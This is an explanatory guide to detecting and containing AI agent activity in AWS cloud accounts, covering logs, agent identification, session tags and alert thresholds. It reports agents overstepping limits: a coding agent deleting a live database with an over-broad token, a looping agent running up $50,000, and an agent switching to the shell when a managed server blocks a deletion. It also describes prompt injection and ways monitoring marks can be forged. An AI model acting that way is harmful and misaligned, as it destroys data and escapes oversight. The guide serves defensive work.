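# Responding to AI agent activity in cloud accounts as the number of agents grows

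## Cloud accounts, AI agents and the parts of a response framework

Incident response is the work of finding a problem in an organisation's computer systems, judging how bad it is, stopping it and restoring the systems. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, are a growing part of what can go wrong. In a company's cloud systems, those actions can include reading customer data, deleting storage and renting more machines. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the consultancy Deloitte, where most of the team work: 74% of organisations expect to make at least moderate use of agents by 2027, and 21% say they have a mature way of governing them.

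A response framework is a set of rules that a security team sets in advance for which agent actions raise an alert, who reviews the alert, who can make which decisions, and how to cut the agent off. Most of it relies on ordinary cloud tools that existed before agents.

### The account and the permission to act in it

A customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, holds one or more accounts. Each database, file store and virtual machine that the customer creates belongs to one account. According to AWS, nothing in one account can access anything in another by default, so a company that keeps its test and live systems in separate accounts limits the damage that a mistake in the test systems can do to the live ones. AWS also allocates costs by account, so an account's costs are a natural place to look for an agent's overspending.

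A person or program needs an identity to act in an account. A user is an identity that belongs to one person or program and can have long-term credentials, such as a password or an access key. A role is an identity that different people or programs can take on. AWS's *IAM roles* (IAM is Identity and Access Management, the AWS permission system) explains that a role has a trust policy, which lists who may take it on, and a permissions policy, which lists what the holder may do. Whoever takes on a role temporarily gives up their own permissions and uses the role's.

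Taking on a role starts a session, or period of use, for which AWS issues temporary credentials. According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, these last from a few minutes to several hours. A role session can last at most 12 hours, or one hour if the program used one role to take on another. After that, AWS no longer accepts the credentials. But a program can request a new set before the old one expires, as long as it still has permission to do so. Expiry alone therefore won't stop a misbehaving agent, and ending a session early is a separate task that is harder than it sounds.

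Roles suit agents well because nobody has to store a permanent key in the agent's code, where an attacker could find it. In *Agentic security*, AWS vice president Gee Rittenhouse recommends giving every agent its own identity and temporary credentials that grant only the access it needs.

### One request, from instruction to log record

The example throughout is Pellworth, an invented parcel delivery company that keeps its live and test systems in two AWS accounts. It starts with 10 agents, which one team built and knows by name. It grows to 200, working in most departments, and then to 5,000, many of which other programs start and stop without anyone watching. These fleet sizes are round numbers, not survey results, and they are far enough apart that a method that works at one size has a fair chance of failing at the next.

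One of the first 10 agents tidies up storage. An engineer types an instruction: delete the old disk backups that we no longer need.

1. The agent program sends the instruction to a language model, along with a description of the tools on offer. One tool lists the backups in the account and another deletes a backup.
2. The model answers with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and the values to give it. It asks for the list first, reads the result, and then picks the backups that count as "old" and "no longer needed". Nobody at Pellworth wrote a rule for that, so the model's reading of the words settles it.
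3. The agent program turns each tool call into a request to AWS and signs it with the session's temporary credentials. The request must also carry a session token, which AWS uses to validate those credentials.
4. AWS checks the role's permissions. The role may delete backups, so AWS deletes the backup.
5. CloudTrail, the AWS activity log, stores a record of the request.

AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* shows entries that record the time, the identity behind the request, the service, the action and its parameters, the network address it came from, and whether the action changed something or only read it. When a program used a role, the entry also gives the role's name, the session's name and the time AWS issued the credentials, according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*. A responder at Pellworth could therefore learn that a session of the storage-cleaning role deleted a particular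 backup at 14:02. The record doesn't include the engineer's instruction or anything about why the model picked that backup. An engineer or an ordinary script using the same role could leave an entry that looks much the same, unless Pellworth marks its agents' sessions.

CloudTrail's default settings leave a larger gap. Its standing logs include management events but leave out data events, because these are often very numerous. Management events are operations on the resources themselves, such as creating a network, changing a permission or deleting a disk backup. Data events are operations on or inside a resource, such as reading a stored file. If Pellworth's agent read every customer address in the file store instead of deleting backups, a log with default settings would not record the reading. AWS also classes much of the activity on Amazon Bedrock, its platform for running models and agents,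 as data events, so a company has to switch that logging on too. The log files don't list events in any specific order, so a responder has to sort them by time to follow what happened.

Meghnagi and colleagues recommend that companies keep, in addition to the cloud provider's log, at least the prompts, the model's outputs, the tool calls, the agent's searches of company documents, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. They also want a shared identifier to link these records, since a single compromised session may run through several agents and tools before its purpose becomes visible. Keeping the records raises privacy problems because prompts routinely contain personal data, and a log that the company is not legally allowed to keep cannot help an investigation. Still, a responder could find the instruction behind Pellworth's deletions only in these additional records.

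### From event to restoration

Suppose the agent deletes 340 backups in ten minutes, and some of them were the only copies of last year's billing data. To decide what to do next, a security team would usually consult Special Publication 800-61 from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2025) announced the final version of Revision 3 on 3 April 2025.

The revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), starts from the *event*, which is any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. Nearly everything counts as an event, including a login, a software update and each of the 340 deletions, and most events need no one's attention.

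An *alert* is an event, or a measurement over many events, that meets some condition and therefore goes before a responder or an automatic rule. Nelson and colleagues use the word without defining it, but they are clear about the need. The volume of potentially harmful events is too high for people to read through, so software has to filter it down to a quantity they can handle. Pellworth's rule raises an alert when one role deletes more than 50 backups within an hour. (Fifty is a guess. Choosing the number properly takes some arithmetic about false alarms.)

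*Triage* is the first sorting of an alert by probable cause, consequence and urgency. In the NIST guidance, the responder first verifies that an incident has happened, then estimates how severe it is and how fast the team must act. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, because no team has the staff for it. At Pellworth, triage means finding out whether other copies of the deleted backups exist, and there are none for the billing data.

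An *incident* is narrower than an alert. NIST uses the definition in US federal law, which covers two kinds of event. The first is an event that, "without lawful authority", puts information or a computer system at risk of being improperly read, altered or made unavailable, or is about to do so. The second is an event that breaks, or is about to break, the law or the organisation's own security and acceptable-use policies. An alert that fits neither description is a false alarm or, at most, an engineering problem.

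*Escalation* means passing a decision, within a set time, to someone with more authority or knowledge. Nelson and colleagues use "escalation" for adding resources or changing time frames, and "elevation" for bringing in higher management. The distinction matters little when an agent acts quickly, because the responder tends to need both at once. Pellworth's responder might need the finance department to say how much the billing data matters, and a manager to approve stopping an agent that other work depends on.

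*Containment* stops the harm from continuing before anyone repairs the cause. Here it means halting the cleaning agent or removing its ability to delete. The team can then deal with the cause, a step NIST calls eradication, perhaps by narrowing the role's permissions so that the agent can no longer access billing backups. *Restoration*, which NIST calls recovery, brings systems back to normal operation and confirms that they work. Pellworth can't restore the billing data if no other copy exists.

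The sequence is event, alert and triage, followed by escalation, containment and restoration if the alert turns out to be an incident. Real cases are less orderly. Nelson and colleagues expect some recovery work to begin during the response, and they suggest letting security software carry out some containment automatically, which can put containment before triage.

The 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Revision 3 replaced it with six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Lessons can come from any of them at any time. The older cycle suited a period when incidents were rare and a team could usually recover in a day or two, but Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months. They also left out detailed instructions because,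 they say, the details change too often and vary too much between organisations for one static document. The new edition therefore provides the terms and the order of work, and a company with agents has to write the detailed instructions itself.

### Where agents strain the sequence

Agents choose their actions at run time, so a responder can't work out what one will do by reading its code, as they could with an ordinary script. AWS points out that the same prompt can produce an acceptable response on one request and a policy violation on the next. Detection therefore has no fixed list of expected actions to check against and has to rely on a baseline, the measured normal behaviour of that agent or its class. For investigation, Meghnagi and colleagues observe that a malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in another, so investigators have to reconstruct what happened from logs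 and can't count on reproducing it. Engineers have always met some faults they couldn't reproduce, but with agents this is normal. It also makes restoration harder, because one clean test run after a repair proves little. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend re-running a standing set of test cases after every fix.

Agents also act in seconds. Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer at AWS, told a 2025 conference panel that if no human takes part in a system's actions and something goes wrong, "it might go wrong much more quickly", according to Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI requires rethink of cloud security strategy*. Neither she nor Rittenhouse gives a measured time, and AWS sells the monitoring products that their argument favours, but the Pellworth figures illustrate the same problem. At 340 deletions in ten minutes, the agent passes the limit of 50 after about a minute and a half.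 If the log record arrives at once and a responder opens the alert fifteen minutes later, a respectable time for a person, the agent will have finished more than six minutes earlier.

An agent acts as fast as a script, but it improvises, whereas someone can review a script's deletions before it runs. Employees improvise too, but at human speed. The agent's combination of speed and improvisation makes it awkward to leave every decision until an alert has reached a person. AWS therefore argues for a tiered response, in which software contains some agent behaviours immediately and people judge the rest.

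The third property is that an agent may cause harm with no attacker present. All seven example incidents that Nelson and colleagues list begin with an attacker, but Pellworth's did not. The credentials were valid, the role allowed every deletion, and the only faults were a loosely worded instruction and the model's reading of it. Whether this counts as an incident under NIST's definition is debatable. The first half of the definition requires an occurrence "without lawful authority", and the agent arguably had authority. The second half requires a breach of law or policy, which exists only if Pellworth had already written down what the agent must leave alone. A company that wants its responders to treat such cases as incidents should write those limits before it deploys the agent.

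Guidance written specifically for AI doesn't fully close this gap. Meghnagi and colleagues say that an AI incident need not involve malware, a stolen credential or a network intrusion, yet they define it by "AI-specific attack vectors" such as prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions. That definition excludes an agent that simply misjudges its task. Rittenhouse comes closer when he says, in Computer Weekly's report, that an independent agent "really does look like a potential insider threat". The comparison works for detection, since in both cases the access is legitimate and only the behaviour is wrong. It works less well for the response after detection, because NIST's advice on malicious insiders is to notify human resources, which doesn't apply to an agent.

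Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, go further and include agents that act against the systems they run in. Their agenda draws on an expert workshop and interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society. Participants ranked incident-response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness. The ranking is expert opinion, not a count of incidents, and some authors disclose that they work for companies whose services the recommendations could help sell. Still, it suggests that people close to the problem consider the existing playbooks unfinished.

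Triage changes when an incident has no attacker. Two of the six example factors that Nelson and colleagues give for judging an incident's risk, the character of the threat actor and the stage of the observed activity, mean little in that case. The others still apply: how critical the asset is, how the incident affects operations and data, and whether the organisation can recover. A responder looking at 340 deletions can't tell at first whether an outsider planted an instruction or the engineer's own instructions were loosely worded, and may have to stop the agent before finding out.

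## How to tell an agent's actions from a person's

An agent-generated event is a log record of an action that a language model chose and its agent program carried out. A person may have set the goal, but the model chose the specific action and its parameters. The records of Pellworth's 340 deletions are agent-generated events because the engineer asked only for a tidy-up, and the model decided which backups counted as old.

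When an engineer deletes a backup by hand, the record isn't agent-generated, because she made the choice herself. The same is true when a nightly script deletes every backup older than 90 days, because whoever wrote the script chose the rule and a responder can read it. The case is less clear when an agent proposes a deletion and an engineer clicks "approve", but it makes sense to count the event as agent-generated, because the model still picked the backup. If an agent writes a clean-up script that then runs every night for a year, only the actions in the agent's own session count as agent-generated, because after that the script is an ordinary program.

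Attackers use agents too. Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed an attack on 28 November 2025 in which someone with stolen AWS credentials gained administrator rights in less than ten minutes. Several signs suggested that the attacker was using language models to write code and make decisions during the attack. If so, many of the resulting records came from an agent that didn't belong to the company under attack. Pellworth can pause its own agent and ask the agent's owner what it was supposed to be doing, but these steps don't help against an attacker's agent.

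A cloud log records whose credentials signed a request and, in some cases, how it arrived, but it has no field for whether a person or an agent decided to make it. Every sign of agent activity is therefore indirect, and some are easy to fake.

### Requests through AWS's managed servers

Many agents reach AWS through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that provides the tools and carries out the agent's calls. AWS runs several MCP servers for its customers. One of them, the AWS MCP Server, lets an agent use more than 15,000 AWS operations. Companies can also run their own MCP servers.

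For the servers it runs, AWS adds two condition keys, which are facts about a request that a permission rule can check. AWS describes them in *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers*:

- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true when the request came through any AWS-managed MCP server.
- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` holds the name of the server, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`.

Customers get the keys without configuring anything. Pellworth could let a developer delete stored files herself but forbid the same deletion when it comes through the server using her permissions. It could also use one rule to block all requests through the server across its accounts. Sonrai Security's *Enforcing AI Governance Across AWS Organizations* gives an example of such a rule, in which an agent asked the managed server to list the account's file stores and AWS refused.

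AWS's reference page is inconsistent about `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`. It gives the key's value as false when someone calls a service directly, but it also lists the key as present only when a managed server makes the request. A rule that denies deletions when the key is true works either way, but one that allows deletions only when the key is false could lock out the engineers if their direct calls don't include the key.

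The keys themselves are for permission rules. In CloudTrail, the server's name appears in three ordinary fields. If a Pellworth agent read a customer file through the managed server, the main fields would look like this, following a sample in AWS's *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol*:

```
eventName:        GetObject               read one stored file
userIdentity:     DeveloperRole/maria     role and session in use
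invokedBy:        aws-mcp.amazonaws.com   managed server sent it
sourceIPAddress:  aws-mcp.amazonaws.com   caller's address is gone
userAgent:        aws-mcp.amazonaws.com   caller's software is gone
eventCategory:    Data                    off by default
```

The record identifies Maria's session and the server, but not the agent. If she runs three agents on the same session, their records look alike. The server's name also replaces the network address and the software name, which responders often use to spot stolen credentials.

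The last line matters most for a new deployment. AWS classifies calls passed on by its managed servers as data events, which a log with default settings leaves out. The AWS sample shows a file being read, which is a data event whoever does it, so it doesn't show whether the classification also covers operations such as deleting a disk backup. If it does, a default log would record an engineer's deletion but not the agent's. Pellworth should delete a test backup through the server and check where the record appears.

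CloudTrail can separately record the agent's call to the MCP server, also as a data event. According to AWS's guide to logging for the AWS MCP Server, this record includes the exact parameters the agent sent, the server's response and an identifier for the MCP session. Tool names appear in the log without the `aws___` prefix, so a search for `aws___retrieve_skill`, the name on the developer's screen, would miss the entry for `retrieve_skill`.

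Since 8 July 2026, agents have been able to sign in to AWS's MCP server through OAuth, a standard way to let a program act for someone without giving it their password. When an agent signs in this way, CloudTrail also records which client program asked for access, and AWS attaches a sign-in session identifier, `aws:SignInSessionArn`, to the calls that follow. A responder can use this identifier to connect those calls to one sign-in by one program.

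A caller can't forge the two MCP keys, because AWS adds them inside its own service. But they prove only that the request came through a managed server. AWS offers a sign-in method for "AI agents and automated applications", so an ordinary script can also use the server, and its requests will carry the same keys. An attacker whose stolen credentials allow access to the server could presumably do the same, and the attacker's requests would then look like those of the company's own agents.

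### Session tags on a company's own servers

A company that runs its own MCP server has to supply the mark itself. The server's code must attach session tags, which are short labels, when it takes on a role. AWS calls this request AssumeRole. For Pellworth's storage agent the record might include:

```
eventName:        AssumeRole              start a role session
roleArn:          agent-storage-cleaner   role it takes on
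roleSessionName:  cleanup-run-8841        name the code chose
principalTags:    AccessType = AI         the mark
                  MCPServer = storage     which server set it
```

The tags stay active for the whole session, and permission rules can check them on every request. AWS directs responders to the AssumeRole record in the log to find the tags. Someone investigating a suspicious deletion has to get the session name from the deletion's log record, then search for the AssumeRole record with the same session name.

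This search only works if the session names differ. AWS's sample code calls its session `mcp-server-session`, and if ten agents shared a role and used that name unchanged, a responder would have to tell them apart by when AWS issued their credentials. Pellworth puts a run number in each name.

Session tags are much easier to forge than the MCP keys, because whoever makes the AssumeRole request writes them. AWS says the customer must trust that nobody has modified the server's code. An attacker who controls the server could leave the tag off or change its value. An engineer with permission to use the role could add the AI tag to her own session, perhaps by copying a script. Pellworth can require the tag to assume the role, which catches a programmer who forgets it but doesn't prevent false tags.

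Some programs identify themselves in the user-agent field, a line of text that software sends with its requests. AWS News' *Controlling AWS API calls from Amazon Q Developer* (2025) reports that Amazon's coding assistant adds one marker when it runs in a terminal and another when it runs in a code editor, and that permission rules can check both. The caller controls this text, and botocore's *useragent.py*, part of the Python library that many AWS programs use, lists four settings for modifying it. The AWS command line also puts a session ID there, which could help group commands, but Classmethod's *Trying Out Disabling the Session ID with the AWS CLI Environment Variable* (2026) describes a setting from July 2026 that turns it off. User-agent text is good enough for counting how much staff use an assistant, but it's a poor basis for a security rule.

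### When an agent runs a shell command

Suppose Maria asks a coding agent on her laptop to clear out some test files. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Kiro have a shell tool that lets the model run commands. The model picks a folder and deletes it with the AWS command line, using Maria's credentials. The request goes straight to AWS without passing through an MCP server, so AWS adds no key and no server code attaches a tag. The record shows Maria's role, her session and the AWS command line, just as it would if she had typed the command herself.

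The event still meets the definition of agent-generated, because the model chose the folder, but CloudTrail can't show that it does. A count of agent activity based on AWS's two marks will therefore usually be too low wherever agents have a shell. An agent can also easily get around a rule that forbids deletions through the managed server, even without bad intentions. If the server blocks a deletion, the model may try the command line next.

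AWS calls this a "scope boundary" and recommends that agents use MCP servers where possible. That is reasonable advice for agents a company builds itself, but it helps less with coding agents, which are useful largely because they can use the shell.

Better evidence may exist on the laptop. Endpoint security software records which program started which, so a deletion that began with the agent appears beneath it in a tree of processes. Sophos, which sells such software, shows such a tree for Claude Code, in which a browsing add-on used a script to decrypt sensitive browser data. To use this evidence, Pellworth needs the software on every developer's machine and has to match its timestamps with CloudTrail's.

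An attacker's agent that uses stolen credentials directly also leaves neither AWS mark. In a worked example from AWS, the thief used a virtual machine's role, and the responder connected the events through the role, the network address and a field about how the machine received its credentials. The user-agent text showed the AWS command line on Windows, which would be odd for a Linux server. Clues like these can show that someone has stolen the credentials, but not whether a person or a model chose the commands.

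Because the marks that distinguish an agent's actions from a person's fail here, only controls that don't depend on them still work. AWS starts by assuming that an agent could use any permission it has. If Maria's role can't delete files in the live account, neither can her agent, whether it goes through a server or a shell.

That would also stop Maria, who may need to delete live files now and then, so AWS recommends giving the agent a separate role with narrower permissions than hers. The role's name then appears in every record of the agent's actions, including those from shell commands. The security team can also add a permissions boundary, which limits what the role may do. The agent can do only what both the role's own policy and the boundary allow: if the policy covers reading, writing and deleting but the boundary covers only reading and writing, the agent can't delete. A service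 control policy sets a similar limit for a whole account.

The role name can be misleading because Maria configures the agent on her own laptop and may give it her usual role to save time. Even if she chooses the right role, an agent with a shell may be able to find her other credentials on the same machine. Pellworth could run coding agents in a separate environment that holds only the agent's credentials, or remove the shell from agents that don't need it. The first option is somewhat less convenient, but it makes the role name much more reliable.

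### Three logs and how to join them

Even if a mark perfectly distinguished the agent's actions from the engineer's, Pellworth still wouldn't know what the engineer had asked for, so a responder needs records from the model and the agent program as well as CloudTrail.

| Log | What it holds | What it misses | Default state |
|---|---|---|---|
| API activity (CloudTrail) | Requests to AWS, with the time, role, session and parameters | The engineer's instruction, the model's reasons, actions outside AWS | Management events on, data events off |
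| Model prompts and responses (Amazon Bedrock) | The text that went into the model and what came back, including the tool calls it asked for | Whether the agent program carried out those calls, and any model that the company uses outside Bedrock | Off |
| Agent trace (the agent program) | The steps of one run in order, from the instruction to the tool results | Whatever the builder left out, and often the separate actions inside a script that the agent ran | Depends on the program |

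CloudTrail is on in every AWS account, but it shows only recent events. A company that wants a lasting record has to create a trail, which is a setting that delivers the log files to storage. Data events cost extra, according to AWS's *Logging data events*, but a company can limit the cost by logging only selected operations. For example, Pellworth might log every read of customer addresses but not reads of product photos.

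The log of prompts and responses can partly fill the gap that shell commands leave. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude High Risk Filesystem and Exec Tool Invocation* is a detection rule that searches this log for requests to run commands or write files. It works only if the company has switched on Bedrock's invocation logging and the coding agent gets its model through Bedrock. Coding agents routinely run commands, so ordinary development work can trigger the rule, as Splunk warns.

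Agent traces are the easiest of the three to read and probably the easiest to tamper with. The agent program writes its own trace, so anyone who takes over the program can change what it writes. A coding agent's trace may also exist only on the developer's laptop. CloudTrail is a useful check because the agent doesn't write it. If the trace lists 12 deletions and CloudTrail lists 340, a responder should believe CloudTrail and find out why the trace is missing the rest.

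Joining the logs takes a shared identifier of the kind that Meghnagi and colleagues recommend. Pellworth's agent program gives each run a number and uses it everywhere it can:

1. The program starts run 8841 and writes the engineer's instruction in the trace.
2. It calls the model and notes the request identifier that comes back, so that a responder can find the same call in the Bedrock log.
3. It takes on its role under the session name `cleanup-run-8841`. The records of its requests to AWS then carry that name.
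4. If it uses the AWS MCP Server, it also notes the MCP session identifier, which leads to the record of each tool call.

A responder who finds a suspicious deletion can read the run number in the session name, open the trace and see the engineer's instruction. Without the number, the responder would have to match records by time, which might work for ten agents but not for hundreds acting in the same minute. The session name also helps the responder cut off a single run while the agent's other work continues.

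### How late the record arrives

According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, CloudTrail delivers log files about five minutes after a request on average, but AWS doesn't guarantee this time. Tracebit, a security vendor, measured the delay for files delivered to Amazon's file storage and found AWS's figure accurate.

At Pellworth, if the record of the deletion that exceeds the limit of 50 takes five minutes to arrive, the agent has deleted about 220 backups by then, roughly two thirds of the total. An automatic rule that reads the log files can save at most the remaining 120. A company that plans to stop agents automatically should therefore measure the logging delay in its own accounts, including the slowest cases, because an average doesn't show them. AWS also makes the events available through EventBridge, a service that can start a program when an event occurs, and the company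 should measure the delay there separately.

The agent program has no such delay, because it can count deletions before it sends them and stop at 50. But as with the trace, someone who controls the program can remove the counter. Pellworth would want both the program's limit, for its speed, and CloudTrail, for a record that the agent can't edit.

### A minimum record for each agent

A session name is only useful if someone can look up what it refers to. Pellworth keeps a short record for every agent, and the one for storage cleaning looks like this:

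| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Storage team, with a named lead and an on-call number |
| Role | `agent-storage-cleaner`, live account, used by no person and no other agent |
| Purpose | Delete disk backups of test systems that are more than 90 days old |
| Permitted actions | List all backups; delete backups with the label "test"; never delete billing backups |
| Means of revocation | How to stop the program and end the role's sessions, and who may do it |

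The purpose and the permitted actions inform the responder. If Pellworth adopts them as policy, they also provide the written limits without which the 340 deletions might not count as an incident. AWS should enforce as many of these limits as possible through the role's permissions, since the model may misread its instructions.

The record goes out of date quickly. AWS observes that developers tend to add permissions as an agent gains new tools and seldom remove the old ones, so it recommends a review every quarter. It also suggests tagging every agent role, for example with `Usage = Agent`, so the security team can list the roles across all accounts and find those without a permissions boundary. One person can keep the records for 10 agents in a spreadsheet, but with 5,000 agents, many of which run for only minutes, the program that starts an agent has to attach it to an existing record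 automatically or block it from starting.

A search for tagged roles won't find coding agents that run under a developer's role. Pellworth has to find those by checking which coding agents its developers have installed.

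## Setting alert thresholds for one agent

Pellworth's limit of 50 deletions an hour is an alert threshold, the condition an event or measurement must meet to raise an alert. Thresholds come in three kinds, which differ mainly in what the security team has to know before setting them.

| Threshold | When it raises an alert | Example for the storage agent | What the team must know first |
|---|---|---|---|
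| Forbidden action | A listed action happens once | The agent switches off the activity log | Which actions the agent never needs |
| Fixed limit | A count or a sum of money passes a set number | More than 50 deletions in an hour | How much the agent does at its busiest, and what loss the company can bear |
| Deviation from a baseline | A measurement leaves its normal range | Far more deletions than in earlier clean-ups | How the agent normally behaves |

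### Forbidden actions

The forbidden list for almost any agent should include stopping the logs and widening permissions. Stopping the logs hides whatever the agent does next, and widening permissions removes the limits on its other actions. Pellworth's storage agent doesn't need to do either, so if it attaches a new policy to its own role, someone should check immediately.

Security teams don't have to write all of these rules themselves. *AWS CloudTrail Log Suspended*, a rule from the log-search software company Elastic, raises an alert on one successful `StopLogging` call, which suspends a CloudTrail log. Elastic considers planned suspensions rare and tells responders to check the maintenance tickets for one. *AWS CloudTrail Important Change* (vitaliy0x1, 2020), an open rule, also covers changing and deleting a log's settings. It can therefore catch someone redirecting a log to different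 storage without stopping it, but it also raises more false alarms because engineers sometimes change these settings for good reasons.

Elastic's rule ignores failed attempts. Pellworth should record an agent's failed attempts too, at a lower urgency. If AWS refuses the storage agent's request to stop the logs, the permissions have worked, but the agent has still tried something far outside its job.

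Rules written for every customer can also miss agents by design. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Agent Created by IAM User or Root* raises an alert when someone creates an agent with the credentials of a user or the account owner. It leaves out role sessions because ordinary deployment software, which varies too much between customers, uses them. But a company's own agents also use roles, so the rule would miss a Pellworth agent that created another agent. Pellworth knows that its storage role never creates agents, so it can write a narrower rule for that role that should almost never raise a false alarm.

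### Fixed limits and the $50,000 loop

A list of forbidden actions doesn't help when an agent does something permitted far too often. Mandiant (2026), Google's incident-response business, included such a case in its September report on AI risk. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 costly calls in less than an hour. The loop, which involved no attacker, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

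Suppose the company had set a limit of $1,000. If every call cost the same and the calls came at an even pace over a full hour, the arithmetic is:

```
cost per call       $50,000 / 15,000      =  $3.33
calls to reach it   $1,000 / $3.33        =  300
pace                15,000 / 3,600 s      =  4.17 calls per second
time to reach it    300 / 4.17            =  72 seconds
```

However, an agent's later calls to a language model often cost more, because the agent sends the whole conversation so far with each new call. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* reports an example from the security non-profit OWASP in which the cost of one turn rises from about $0.001 to $0.50 by the hundredth turn. If the accounting agent's cost per call had instead started near zero and risen by the same amount with each call, the $1,000 limit would have tripped after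 about 2,100 calls, or eight and a half minutes. The company would still have lost only $1,000 by then, which is the advantage of limiting money directly.

The agent spends about $14 a second at an even pace. If the spending figure takes five minutes to reach the rule, the bill is about $5,200 when the alert appears. If a responder then needs fifteen minutes to stop the agent, the bill reaches nearly $18,000, unless an automatic rule suspends the agent first. That is still much less than $50,000, but a company that wants to lose no more than $1,000 has to track spending inside the agent program or at the service that passes on its calls.

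Limits also have to cover totals. In OWASP's example, no single request exceeds its budget, yet many long sessions together cost hundreds of dollars. Forcepoint, a security vendor, simulated a research agent that read a poisoned source with an endless supply of "related topics". Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10 and stopped there only because the researchers had capped the demonstration. With a call budget, a limit on how deep it could follow topics, and an automatic stop, it made one call. Forcepoint switched on all three controls together, so the result doesn't show which of them reduced the number of calls.

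A spending limit on one agent can miss spending by someone else. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a thief who used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. At an even pace, a $1,000 limit would have tripped after about 500 calls, or half a minute, but only if it covered the whole account, because the calls didn't come from one of the company's agents. Another group first tested its stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts, and no sensible spending limit would catch that stage.

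To choose a limit, Pellworth can start from the most the agent has legitimately done in an hour and the largest loss the company would accept. If the storage agent has legitimately deleted at most 38 backups in an hour, a limit of 50 leaves some room above normal work. But if losing even 20 backups would be unacceptable, no single number works, and Pellworth needs separate limits, such as 50 deletions for test backups and none for billing backups. A single limit also works poorly for an accounting agent, because one that suits most days would raise alerts over normal work at the end of the month.

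### PocketOS and the single call

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem and used an access token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Crane wrote that one call removed the database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

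No rate limit could have helped, because a rate limit has to allow at least one call. A limit of zero is a forbidden-action rule, which would have caught the deletion but reported it too late to prevent it. Comparing the agent's activity to a baseline would also have been too late, because although deleting a live volume was surely unusual for this agent, the comparison could detect it only after the volume was gone.

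A narrower permission could have prevented the deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Abdelwahab says the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project, but he concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

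Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that the call had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere. He doesn't say which copy Railway used. PocketOS was fortunate, because Railway didn't promise such recovery at the time. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told a customer who had lost a different volume on 13 April that deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, were immediate and permanent. Customers could undo only deletions made in the dashboard, and only within 48 hours.

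Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that volume deletions through the API now have the same 48-hour delay. Abdelwahab writes that the problem "can't happen moving forward", which is too strong, since the delay only helps if someone notices within two days. But the delay makes a forbidden-action alert far more useful. An alert is in time if the action is logged and someone responds before the harm becomes permanent. At PocketOS there was no time for this, whereas delayed deletion allows 48 hours. If Pellworth's backups had the same delay, an alert that arrived after all 340 deletions would still be early enough to save the billing data.

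### Choosing what to measure

Forbidden actions and fixed limits depend on someone foreseeing the problem. A baseline can catch behaviour that nobody thought to forbid, such as a support agent reading hundreds of customer records when it normally reads one at a time.

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* advises teams to start from general categories: the rate of calls, the amount of data read, the frequency of decisions, the error rate and the resources used. The team then picks specific measurements for each type of agent, because a generic threshold either raises false alarms or misses real problems. AWS gives three examples:

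- For a customer-support agent, the volume of outgoing email and the number of retrievals across different customers.
- For a coding agent, the rate of code commits and the commands it runs.
- For a data-analysis agent, the number of queries and of joins, which are queries that combine several tables.

Running 200 commands in an hour may be ordinary for a coding agent but alarming for a support agent. Different measurements also help detect different kinds of harm. A support agent that retrieves records across many customers may be leaking personal data, even if its total calls haven't changed.

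The order of an agent's actions can also matter. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (March 2026) suggests looking for illogical chains of tool use, such as reading a database and then immediately calling an outside service, and for sudden changes in the ratio of a model's input text to its output text. The database example needs adapting to each agent. Pellworth's support agent, for example, routinely looks up a delivery and then emails the customer. A more useful rule for that agent would compare the recipient's address with the customer record the agent has just read.

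Unusual spending can be a sign of a security problem as well as waste. In October 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and four allied agencies published guidance on the use of tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge for models. They recommend sending token counts to the security team's monitoring system because a spike may mean that someone is stealing data, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*. In many companies only the finance department would see those counts, probably weeks later.

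Repeated tool failures may have been an earlier sign of the accounting agent's problem than its bill. Churchill (2026) retells Mandiant's case in a vendor blog post, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, and adds that the loop began when the agent encountered a corrupted value and its formatting tool failed. If that tool kept failing at the pace calculated above, the agent would have reached a limit of 20 consecutive failures within about five seconds. Nobody has shown that the tool kept failing, but consecutive failures are easy to count and don't require billing data.

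### How an anomaly band is computed

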